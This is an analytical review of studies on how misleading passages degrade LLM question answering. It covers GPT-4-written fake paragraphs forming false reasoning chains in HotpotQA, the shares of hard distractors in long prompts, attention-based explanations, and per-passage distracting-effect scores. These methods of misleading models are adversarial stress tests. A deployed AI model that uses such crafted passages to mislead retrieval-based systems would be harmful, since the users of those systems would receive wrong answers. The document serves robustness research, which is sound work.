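| Llama-2-70B | 66.1 → 53.9 | 12.1 (18%) | 72.7 → 51.3 | 21.4 (29%) |
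| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.9 → 50.1 | 17.7 (26%) | 68.7 → 43.4 | 25.3 (37%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 → 56.0 | 20.6 (27%) | 78.5 → 43.1 | 35.4 (45%) |
| Longformer | 81.0 → 66.1 | 14.8 (18%) | 85.1 → 50.7 | 34.4 (40%) |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 → 79.9 | 7.2 (8%) | 91.1 → 77.0 | 14.1 (15%) |

Every model's F1 fell further with four fakes than with two. GPT-3.5 was still slightly ahead of Llama-2-70B with two, but 8 points behind it with four.

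The "up to 45%" drop in Bhuiya and colleagues' abstract matches a single entry in this table, GPT-3.5 with four fakes. It accurately describes a bad case, but a reader could easily mistake it for the typical result or the best model's. The average relative drop for the four LLMs in the main experiment was 27%, and GPT-4 never lost more than about 15%.

At least one relative drop was larger than 45%. When the results are split by the kind of detail altered in the fake paragraphs, Llama-2-13B's F1 fell from 41.7 to 22.2 in one group, a relative drop of 47%. It lost fewer points than GPT-3.5 did with four fake paragraphs, but it also started from a much lower score.

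The averages in the first table mostly reflect questions with two fakes rather than four. Mixtral's average with fakes was 48.4, which is three quarters of the way from its score with four (43.4) to its score with two (50.1), so about three quarters of the questions must have had two. The other models' scores imply a similar mix. With an even split, GPT-3.5's average drop would have been about 28 points rather than 24.

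### How much weight can GPT-4's result bear?

GPT-4 was expensive to run, so Bhuiya and colleagues tested it on only 250 questions. They alternated between two and four fake paragraphs per question, with about 125 questions for each number.

The GPT-4 test also used only one type of example, in which the fake paragraphs formed a complete false chain and involved altered names. The other models' scores cover a mixture that includes unconnected fake paragraphs. Three of the other four LLMs lost more F1 with connected paragraphs than with unconnected ones, so GPT-4's test probably wasn't easier. Its smaller losses likely reflect a real advantage, though the exact gap is uncertain.

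With 125 questions, chance can move a score by several points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out formulas for estimating how much. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the one that the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions:

- standard error of a score = √(s × (1 − s) / n)
- standard error of a drop = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

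Here s is the score as a fraction, n is the number of questions, and SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors before and after the fakes are added. r is the correlation between the model's scores on the same questions before and after. A question that is hard with or without the fakes lowers both scores and has little effect on the drop, so a higher correlation makes the estimate of the drop more precise.

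Take GPT-4 with two fakes. Its F1 of 87.1 has a standard error of √(0.871 × 0.129 / 125), or 3.0 points, and its F1 of 79.9 has one of 3.6. The paper doesn't give the correlation. If it was 0.5, a value that Miller uses in an example, the standard error of the drop is 3.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction:

| GPT-4 | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
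| Drop with two fakes | 7.2 | 0.7 to 13.7 |
| Drop with four fakes | 14.1 | 7.6 to 20.6 |
| Difference between the drops | 6.9 | −2.3 to 16.1 |

These intervals are rough. The formula for a single score assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and Miller notes that it tends to overstate the error for fractional scores such as F1. A correlation below 0.5 would widen the intervals, and with a correlation of zero, the interval for two fakes would include a drop of zero.

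GPT-4 almost certainly did worse with four fake paragraphs and probably did worse with two. There is only weak evidence that four were worse for it than two. There is also little reason to think that one group of questions was easier for GPT-4 to begin with, since its starting scores (87.1 and 91.1) differ by about one standard error.

The researchers could have narrowed these intervals without finding more questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing scores question by question, and also asking a model each question several times and averaging the results. For a 164-question test, it estimates a standard error of about 4 points with the question-by-question comparison alone, and 1 or 2 points with averaging as well. In 2024, however, the cost of running GPT-4 repeatedly would have been an obstacle.

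As a rough guide to newer models, *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 87.8% for three 2026 models on 300 of these questions with two fakes. Accuracy is not the same measure as F1.

### GPT-4 wrote the fakes

GPT-4 wrote the fake paragraphs used in the experiment and was also tested on them. Bhuiya and colleagues find it remarkable that a model could be misled by text from an equally strong one. GPT-4's own text might have been easier for it to recognise as out of place among real Wikipedia paragraphs, or it might have been more likely to mislead it than another writer's.

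*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) offers some evidence for the second possibility. In its experiments, models had to answer from a retrieved passage and a model-written one that conflicted with it. They tended to favour the model-written passage, usually most strongly when they had written it themselves. If the same applies here, part of every model's drop in F1 could come from a bias towards machine-written text, with GPT-4 affected most.

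*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports little preference of this kind when models use passages to answer questions, except when a model had written the passages from a particular question and its answer. GPT strongly preferred its own passages of this type, while Llama was roughly neutral. The fake paragraphs in the false chains are similar, since GPT-4 wrote each one around a sub-question and an invented answer. But the passages in the 2024 experiment all contained correct answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to false chains.

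GPT-4's F1 fell less than any other model's, so any preference it had for its own writing can't have been very strong. Bhuiya and colleagues did not test whether such a preference had any effect, which would require having a different model or people write the same false chains and then comparing the drops.

The researchers did not choose false chains by checking which ones fooled a model, a kind of selection that inflates the losses under AddSent. The drops in F1 therefore reflect the method's typical output rather than its most successful examples.

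### Does each false chain cost about 10 points?

Bhuiya and colleagues summarise the effect of more fakes as "about 10 F1 points for every fake reasoning chain on average". Two fake paragraphs normally make up one chain and four make up two, so the claim can be checked by subtracting each model's drop with two fakes from its drop with four:

| Model | Extra loss with four fakes, in points |
|---|---|
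| Llama-2-13B | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.8 |
| Longformer | 19.6 |

The average extra loss in F1 is 8.4 points for the five LLMs and 10.3 with Longformer included, so "about 10" is a fair summary of the average but a poor guide to any particular model. GPT-3.5's extra loss was four times that of Llama-2-13B, and Llama-2-70B was the only LLM within 2 points of 10.

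The comparison is also flawed because the two groups contain different questions. If the questions were the same, each model's scores before the fakes were added would match across the groups, apart from small variations between runs. Instead, Llama-2-13B scored 6.7 points lower on the questions that later received four fakes, and Llama-2-70B scored 6.6 points higher on them.

These differences strongly affect the extra losses. With the fakes in place, Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 in one group and 51.3 in the other, a difference of only 2.6 points. Most of its extra loss of 9.3 points comes from its higher starting score on the questions with four fakes. By contrast, Llama-2-13B's scores with the fakes differ by 10.4 points, but most of that gap already existed without them.

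Comparing the drops is still better than comparing the final scores, because it measures each group against its own starting point. But it can't correct for every difference between the groups. For example, the questions in one group might have been easier to imitate, or their fakes more convincing. To isolate the effect of the second chain, the researchers would have had to ask the same questions with no fakes, then two, then four.

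Chance could also explain some of these extra losses. If the main experiment used all 666 examples that remained after the checks, about 500 had two fakes and about 170 had four. Miller's formulas then give a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 points for each extra loss. GPT-3.5's 14.8 and Longformer's 19.6 are too large to be due to chance. Llama-2-13B's 3.6 could easily be due to chance, and the results for Mixtral and Llama-2-70B are less clear.

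The words "for every" also overgeneralize, because Bhuiya and colleagues tested no more than two chains. The first chain lowered F1 by an average of 15.4 points across the four LLMs in the main experiment, but the second lowered it by only a further 8.8.

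## Does each additional misleading passage do as much harm as the first?

The first few misleading passages usually do most of the harm, and later ones add less. Bhuiya and colleagues tested at most two false chains, which is too few to show a trend. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) provides better evidence. It varied the share of misleading passages from 0 to 100% while keeping the prompt the same length.

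### From no hard distractors to nothing else

Gao and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA and from three sets of mostly simpler questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. They put the gold evidence in a prompt of between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and filled the rest with distractors of about 100 to 150 tokens each. They used three kinds:

- Filler: the same few sentences over and over, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue."
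- Random: arbitrary passages from Wikipedia.
- Hard: Wikipedia passages that a keyword search found for the question, but that don't contain the answer.

GPT-4o-mini checked the hard distractors, and the researchers removed any that gave the answer away. The remaining passages were similar to HotpotQA's ordinary distractors. Nobody wrote them to mislead, so they are milder than the paragraphs about Road Blaster.

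Each prompt mixed hard distractors with either filler or random passages, in shuffled order. The researchers tested twelve proportions of hard distractors, with 200 questions for each combination of model, dataset, length and proportion. They measured accuracy instead of F1, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. Checking whether each answer contained the reference answer had wrongly rejected 36 of 200 HotpotQA answers, for reasons such as "three" in place of "3". A manual check of 400 of GPT-4o-mini's judgments found that it had rejected 17 correct answers.

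These are the accuracies on HotpotQA with 128,000 tokens, where the remaining distractors were filler:

| Model | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.0 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 18.0 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 60.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 18.5 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 0.67 |

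The last column is the share of the total loss that comes from the first 10% of hard distractors:

- drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If every hard distractor did equal harm, making a tenth of the distractors hard would cause a tenth of the full drop in performance, giving a drop ratio of 0.1. The measured ratio was at least 0.67 for every model. Llama-3.1-8B's performance had already fallen by the full amount when a tenth of the distractors were hard.

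As an example, Gao and colleagues give a ratio of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. But in their detailed results, that model's score falls from 68.0 to 45.5 to 32.5, a ratio of 0.63. They probably named the wrong model, because 0.58 matches Llama-3.1-8B, whose score fell from 87.0 to 72.5 to 62.0. Either ratio is about six times what it would be if each passage did equal harm.

### What a single passage costs

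A prompt of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 1,000 distractors, so even 1% is about ten passages. The shorter prompts come closer to showing the effect of one passage. At 8,000 tokens there are about 60 distractors, and 1% appears to mean a single hard one. (The researchers seem to have rounded up. At 4,000 tokens, where 1%, 2% and 3% would all round up to one passage, the three scores are nearly identical.)

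Averaging the scores for the four models and four datasets at 8,000 tokens, again with filler, gives these losses:

| Share of hard distractors | Approximate number | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.7 |
| 2% | 2 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 6 or 7 | 11.3 |
| 100% | 60 | 18.1 |

The first misleading passage accounts for about a fifth of the total loss. The last 50 or so together lower the score by less than 7 points, or about 0.1 points each.

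Llama-3.2-1B, by far the smallest model, strongly affects these averages. Without it, the first passage accounts for 1.9 of the 12.7 points lost, still about nine times its proportional share.

### Exceptions

With filler, at least half of the loss came from the first 10% of hard distractors in most of the 96 combinations of model, dataset and length. That share was below 0.1 in only two combinations, both for Llama-3.1-8B at 4,000 tokens. On PopQA, for example, that model scored 96.0 with no hard distractors, 96.0 with 10%, and 89.0 with 100%.

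The largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, had some of the lower ratios. On PopQA at 128,000 tokens, its score fell from 98.0 to 94.0 over the first 10% and to 80.0 by the end, for a ratio of 0.22. Most of the loss came later, but the first 10% still caused about twice its proportional share.

The results are much less consistent when the other distractors are random Wikipedia passages. On HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0 with no hard distractors, 43.5 with 10%, and 48.0 with 100%. The drop ratio is 5.5, but it is uninformative because the total loss is only one point, and with 200 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by 3 points. In another case, Llama-3.2-1B scored 24.0 both with no hard distractors and with 100%, so the ratio is undefined.

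Random Wikipedia passages lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's score on HotpotQA about as much as hard passages, which were chosen to resemble the question. The model scored 90.0 with only filler, 69.0 with only random passages, and about 69 with only hard ones. Qwen2.5-7B showed nearly the same pattern, scoring 68.5 with filler, 24.5 with random passages and 18.5 with hard ones.

So part of the steep early fall in the HotpotQA table reflects how easy the filler is to ignore. The filler is text about green grass, and a search tool would not return 128,000 tokens of it. But the steep fall doesn't depend entirely on this filler. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.5 with only random passages, 66.0 when 10% were hard, and 62.5 when all were hard. The first 10% therefore accounted for 16.5 points of the 20-point drop, a ratio of 0.83.

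### Competition for attention

Gao and colleagues explain the curve by the way these models distribute attention. To produce the next token of an answer, a model gives each token in the prompt a score, z, for how relevant it is at that moment. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

- weight of a token = exp(z) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Because the denominator sums over all the tokens, a higher score for a distractor reduces the gold passage's weight, even though the gold passage's own score hasn't changed.

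Now add up the exp(z) terms for each kind of text and divide every total by the gold passage's total. Let a be the result for the distractors if all of them were weak (filler or random), b the result if all of them were hard, and c the result for everything else, such as the instructions. If a share p of the distractors is hard, then:

- attention on the gold passage = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

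Hard distractors get higher scores than weak ones, so b is larger than a. The bottom of the fraction can be rearranged as D = 1 + a + c + p(b − a), which rises in a straight line as p increases. Attention is 1/D, and calculus gives the shape of its curve:

- slope = −(b − a) / D²
- rate of change of the slope = 2(b − a)² / D³

The slope is always negative, so adding hard distractors always reduces attention on the gold passage. The second derivative is always positive, so the curve is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. For example, attention halves when D goes from 10 to 20 but falls by only a third when D goes from 20 to 30.

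How sharply the curve bends depends mainly on b/a. If the distractors in a long prompt greatly outweigh the gold passage and the instructions, the 1 and the c hardly matter, and the formula becomes:

- attention ≈ (1/a) × 1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1))

If hard distractors score 4 higher than weak ones on average, b/a is e⁴, or about 55. The attention that remains is then:

| Share of hard distractors | Attention left, as % of the starting level |
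|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 65 |
| 10% | 16 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 1.8 |

The first 10% of hard distractors removes about 84% of the attention, and the other 90% can remove only 14% more.

Gao and colleagues measured the real gap in Llama-3.1-8B. They looked only at the "retrieval heads", the 1–2% of the model's attention units that are mainly responsible for finding relevant text. They used 50 questions to identify these heads and another 150 to measure the scores. The gold passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than filler but only 2 to 3 higher than hard distractors. The average gap between filler and hard distractors was 5.83, which makes b/a about 340.

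This supports the main assumption, but the formula predicts a loss of attention far larger than the measured loss of accuracy. With b/a at 340, the first 10% of hard distractors should remove 97% of the attention on the gold passage, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 87.0 to 72.5, a relative drop of 17%. The mismatch is greater at 1% hard distractors, where the measured gap was 8.0. There the formula also predicts a loss of about 97% of the attention, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

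Models can evidently answer many questions with a small share of their attention on the evidence. The simplified formula exaggerates the fall because it omits the 1 and the c, which would make the fall less steep. So the theory gives a good reason for a curve that falls and then flattens, but it can't predict how many answers a model will get wrong. It also treats the evidence as one passage, which leaves out the main difficulty in HotpotQA, connecting two passages.

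Gao and colleagues tried to use the theory to improve the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by dividing all the attention scores by 0.9 before converting them into weights. This gives more weight to the highest-scoring tokens, which should help the gold passage, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it. That may be right, but the link between attention and accuracy has still not been tested directly.

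### Does filtering help by removing distractors or by shortening the prompt?

If the first few misleading passages do most of the harm, removing half of all the misleading passages in a prompt should hardly improve the answers. Developers of search tools often filter out poor passages, and answers do improve, but this could be because filtering also shortens the prompt.

Gao and colleagues separated the two effects with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one series of prompts they removed only hard distractors, about 20,000 tokens at a time. In the other they removed only random ones. The two series had opposite mixtures throughout:

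| Prompt length | Hard share when removing hard distractors | Hard share when removing random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

As the researchers shortened the prompts to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series, so it hardly mattered which passages they removed. The results differed only at the last step, when accuracy was higher for the prompt with 3% hard distractors than for the one made up almost entirely of them.

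In a second test, the researchers shortened the prompts while holding the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80%. The three curves largely overlapped, and all rose as the prompts got shorter.

Context length can have a large effect. With only hard distractors at every length, Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA fell from 66.5 with 4,000 tokens to 40.0 with 32,000 and 18.5 with 128,000. In a 2025 experiment, researchers padded exam questions to 30,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 24.2%, although the model could still repeat the relevant text word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases. Accuracy also fell when the padding was only whitespace.

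Filtering is therefore still worth doing, but mostly because it shortens the prompt. Gao and colleagues advise developers to focus on keeping hard distractors out in the first place. They concede that it is difficult to get the share of hard distractors close to zero with real search results.

### Guessing between two chains

A false chain can do harm in another way, even in a short prompt. The model may find both the false chain and the correct one but fail to identify which one matches the question.

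Researchers tested this in 2025 with very short texts. One sentence stated that species A is in genus B, and another that genus B is in family C. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence about which family A is in, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to C as the next word. Other versions were about relatives, places, languages and time zones. The places and species had invented names, which made it harder for the model to answer from memory.

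The base version of Llama-2-7B, which lacks the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, did well when the text contained only the true chain. Adding one false chain, about another species, genus and family, halved the probability of the right answer, whatever the topic. With more false chains, the right answer was about as probable as any one of the wrong ones, so the model seemed to be guessing among the families.

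To find out how a model could end up guessing, the researchers trained a very small network with three attention layers on a similar task. Early in training, it used what they call random guessing. In these texts, a genus appears both as the second term of one sentence and as the first term of another, and the two appearances cancelled out in the network. A family appears only as a second term, so the families remained as candidate answers, but the network had no way to connect any of them to the species in the question.

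After about 800 training steps, its performance improved abruptly, as it acquired a sequential query mechanism:

1. In the first layer, the second term in each sentence picks up a copy of the first. Genus B now carries a trace of species A, and family C carries a trace of genus B.
2. In the second layer, the species in the question finds the genus that carries its trace.
3. In the third layer, that genus leads to the right family in the same way.

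A false chain can't interfere with this, because its genus carries the trace of a different species.

Under pure guessing, a model with one true chain and k false ones would be right 1/(k + 1) of the time:

| False chains | Accuracy | Loss from the latest chain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 33% | 17 |
| 3 | 25% | 8 |
| 4 | 20% | 5 |

The second false chain does a third as much harm as the first. This is the simplest case of the attention formula, in which each false chain gets the same weight as the true one and no other text gets any.

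Brief extra training (fine-tuning) largely fixed the problem. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, each with one true chain and one false one. Afterwards the model usually chose the right answer even when the text contained five chains. This suggests that it had learned to follow the chain from the question, at least in short texts built from the same templates, because a model that had only learned to choose better between two chains would probably have done poorly with five.

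With one false chain, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B. With more, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer a higher probability than Llama-2-7B did, and OLMo-7B gave it a lower one. The researchers think the two stronger models were close to an abrupt improvement like the one seen in the small network.

### Do the 2024 results fit?

The models that Bhuiya and colleagues tested had an easier task in one respect, because they wrote out their sub-questions and answers, while Llama-2-7B had to name the family immediately. A model that has written "Spy Hunter" as its first answer no longer has to find the bridge entity and the final answer at once. But that first answer could still be a guess, since Spy Hunter and Road Blaster are both candidates.

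None of the 2024 models guessed all the time. GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 76.6 without false chains and 56.0 with one, whereas pure guessing would have reduced it to about 38. It could have guessed on some questions and read the others correctly. In that case, it would lose half of the guessed answers with one false chain and two thirds with two, so the relative drop with two chains would be 4/3 of the drop with one. If each chain did equal harm, the drop would double.

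The next table compares both predictions with the relative drops in F1:

| Model | One chain | Two chains, if guessing on some questions | Two chains, if equal harm | Two chains, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 23% | 31% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama-2-70B | 18% | 24% | 37% | 29% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 26% | 35% | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | 36% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 11% | 17% | 15% |
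| Longformer | 18% | 24% | 37% | 40% |

The results for all five LLMs fall between the two predictions. The second false chain lowered each LLM's score less than the first did, though for GPT-4 the difference was only 0.3 points. Longformer was the exception, with a larger drop from the second chain than from the first.

This is only suggestive, because the questions with two fake paragraphs were different from those with four, and chance could explain some of the gaps. Some fake paragraphs also didn't form chains, so four of them didn't always make two complete paths to a wrong answer. CRiT-QA can't settle the matter either, because its questions with more fake paragraphs also have more steps.

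Bhuiya and colleagues replaced just two of HotpotQA's eight ordinary distractors with fake paragraphs, and the LLMs' scores fell by between 7 and 21 points. Going by Gao and colleagues' results, the scores should already have levelled off, because all eight original distractors came from a keyword search and so counted as hard by their definition. The levelling off seems to apply when more passages of the same kind are added, while a more misleading kind can make scores fall again.

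## Why does one added passage do more harm than another?

Two passages of the same length can do very different amounts of harm. Bhuiya and colleagues compared several kinds of fake paragraph, which helps separate the harm caused by the false chain from the harm caused by the paragraphs on their own.

### Linked and unlinked fake paragraphs

In a false chain, an invented bridge entity such as Maple Leaf Arena links the two paragraphs. To break the link, Bhuiya and colleagues took the two paragraphs from different false chains. One paragraph might then describe the Lewiston Maineiacs' playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, and the other might describe the seats in a different invented arena.

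In a third version, every fake paragraph came from the second sub-question. The model would read about the seats in two invented arenas, but nothing false about where the team played. These are the drops in F1:

| Model | Linked | Unlinked | Second sub-question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 15.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
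| Longformer | 17.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |

Linked paragraphs did more harm than unlinked ones to both Llama-2 models and Mixtral, but not to GPT-3.5. However, the two groups contain different questions, and chance could explain most of the gaps. If the experiment used all 666 examples, the scores imply that about 400 questions had linked paragraphs and 270 had unlinked ones. By Miller's formulas, the gap between the two groups' drops in score would then have a standard error of about 4 points. Only Llama-2-13B's gap, 8.2 points, is about twice that, so GPT-3.5 may not be a real exception.

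The unlinked paragraphs were still very harmful, doing about four fifths as much damage as the linked ones to Llama-2-70B and Mixtral. This may be because a model can go wrong at the first step without a complete false chain. If it decides that the team played at Maple Leaf Arena, it will find no seat count for that arena. It may then give another arena's count or reply that the text doesn't give one, and both answers score zero. GPT-3.5's results fit this explanation, because it lost 9 points fewer when none of the fake paragraphs concerned the first step, but the difference was less than 3 points for the other LLMs. Bhuiya and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the models gave, so this explanation remains a guess.

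Longformer, the small network trained on HotpotQA, lost more points when all the fakes came from the second sub-question (23.7) than in the main experiment (19.8), while every LLM lost fewer. Only paragraphs from the second sub-question contain a wrong answer of the right type, such as a number of seats, so this version has twice as many such answers as the main experiment. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that models trained on HotpotQA rely more on matching words, which agrees with the AddDoc results. But the LLMs also lost 8 to 16 points with these paragraphs, whereas AddDoc had not lowered their scores.

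### A probable labelling error

Bhuiya and colleagues also compared fake paragraphs made by altering a name, such as Bally Midway, with those made by altering an ordinary word, such as "home". They report that Llama-2-13B did significantly worse with altered names and that the other differences were not significant. The two column labels in their table are probably swapped.

The overall average should be closer to the average of the larger group. After the checks for contradictions, 547 examples had altered names and 119 had altered words. But Llama-2-70B's overall F1 without fakes was 67.7, close to the 70.5 in the column for other words and far from the 51.3 in the column for names. With the labels as printed, the overall average should be about 54.7:

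- (547 × 51.3 + 119 × 70.5) / 666 = 54.7

With the labels exchanged, it should be 67.1, which nearly matches. The other four models show the same pattern. A separate test that used only altered words gave scores without fakes of 39.8 for Llama-2-13B and 49.4 for Llama-2-70B, close to the 41.7 and 51.3 in the column for names.

This is an inference from the numbers, and Bhuiya and colleagues don't mention an error. If it is right, Llama-2-13B lost 19.5 points when ordinary words were altered and 10.0 when names were. That would make sense, because altered ordinary words are more likely than altered names to leave a question unclear, as with home and playoff games.

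### The distracting effect of a single passage

These comparisons only give averages for large groups of paragraphs. To measure individual passages, Amiraz and colleagues showed a model a question with one irrelevant passage. They told it to answer from the passage alone, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They then calculated:

- distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

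A value near 0 means the model would almost certainly decline to answer, and a value near 1 means it would almost certainly give an answer even though the passage contains none. The test takes little compute because it needs only the probability of the first token of the reply.

The researchers used real passages from Wikipedia and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four other kinds:

| Kind | Question | What the passage offers |
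|---|---|---|
| Related topic | When was Abraham Lincoln born? | His son's date of birth |
| Hypothetical | What is a traditional gift for a fifth anniversary? | A hunting trip, in ancient Rome |
| Negation | Do students pay tax? | A denial that they are exempt |
| Uncertain claim | How were the pyramids built? | An embankment that "may have" been used |

(The last two questions are reconstructions from the passages.) A program removed any passage that contained or implied the right answer.

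Of the four kinds of passage, uncertain claims distracted the models most on average, and passages on a related topic distracted them least. This may be because an uncertain claim offers an answer to the question asked, while a passage on a related topic answers a different one.

Even a passage that rejects a wrong answer can lead a model to give that answer. In one example, the question is which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distractor says many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

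Amiraz and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the ranking of passages by how distracting they were was largely the same across models. They conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage, not the model. The size of the effect can still vary widely between models, however. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

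The measure is also less reliable when a model ignores the instruction to decline, because almost any passage then gets a high score, as often happened with Falcon-3-3B. A model might also answer from memory. The researchers therefore use the scores mainly to rank passages for the same question.

The scores do predict harm when the right evidence is present. Amiraz and colleagues put the gold passage in the prompt alone, then with a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). This is a stricter definition of "hard" than Gao and colleagues used. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, and the points lost with each kind of distractor, averaged over both orders of the passages:

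| Model | Accuracy, gold only | Loss with a weak distractor | Loss with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

One hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points, and one weak distractor lowered it by 0.5 to 5. Even the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1 to 80.1 with a weak distractor and to 75.2 with a hard one, although it was given only two passages.

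### Better search can find worse distractors

The irrelevant passages that a search tool ranks highest tend to be the most distracting. Amiraz and colleagues found this with every search method they tried. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the top 20 results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five positions even more distracting.

The likely reason is that search tools and language models make similar mistakes. A passage that appears to answer the question ranks highly in search, and a language model is more likely to use it. A better search tool filters out the obviously irrelevant passages, so the irrelevant ones that remain are harder to recognise. For a question about when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005), the search returned a passage about a later English version that began on the same channel in September 2007. The passage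 had a distracting effect of 1.00 for all seven models.

The comparison covers only irrelevant passages. A better search tool also finds the gold passage more often, so it doesn't necessarily make answers worse overall.

If a search fails to find the answer, its top result can make a model less accurate than it would be with no passage. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested a small, 1.9-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers appeared in its training data. On those from Natural Questions, the model got 22.6% right with no passage, but only 19.4% with an extract from the highest-ranked document that lacked the answer. With a passage that contained the answer, it got 49.2% right. Adding one distractor between that passage and the question lowered this to 44.7%, and adding four lowered it to 37.8%.

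### Contradiction and position

Bhuiya and colleagues designed their false chains not to contradict the gold paragraphs. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, compared two passages that support the same wrong answer and found that a passage that contradicts the evidence can do much more harm. Suppose the question is what California's minimum wage was on January 1, 2015. One passage correctly gives the wage for 2016, while the other falsely says that the same figure applied in 2015.

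The researchers wrote 959 multiple-choice questions of this type, about different times, places and people. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting only questions that a model could answer without any passage. The models chose the wrong answer that the passage supported this often:

| | True passage about something else | False passage about the right thing |
|---|---|---|
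| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| With the gold passage | 0.9% | 21.0% |

Once the gold passage was present, the true passage did almost no harm. The 2024 experiment found large losses even though its fake paragraphs rarely contradicted the evidence, but its questions were much harder than Wang and colleagues'. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models could already answer the questions without a passage, and one gold passage stated the answer for the exact year, place or person in the question. No single paragraph answers the Spy Hunter question, so the model has to rule out Atari as the wrong company before it has identified the game.

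Models often fail to notice that a true passage doesn't apply to the question, even when asked directly. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 of the questions, and the models recognised the mismatch in only 62.4% of cases. Even in those cases, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given only that passage.

The order of the passages also mattered. The models followed the false passage 38.1% of the time when it came before the gold passage, but only 3.9% when it came after. In these prompts the question comes first, so the first passage is closest to it. Gu and colleagues put the question last, and the model did best when the answer passage came immediately before it. Both results suggest that the passage next to the question has the most influence. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, and neither was designed to test this idea.

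### Words with no bearing on the question

Text can interfere even if it offers no answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models become more likely to produce any word that already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. This effect, which they call contextual entrainment, may help explain why a passage that rejects *Smokey and the Bandit II* as the answer can still lead a model to name it.

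Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how the effect changes with model size. Before it chooses the next word, a model gives every candidate a score called a logit, and an increase of 1 multiplies a word's odds by about 2.7. The researchers put a short text before an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and measured how much the text raised the logit of a wrong word within it. They used seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and fitted the results to a power law:

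- rise in logit = a × Nᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters, a is a constant, and b is the exponent. A negative exponent means that the word influences larger models less.

| Added text | Example | Rise, smallest model | Rise, largest model | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 |
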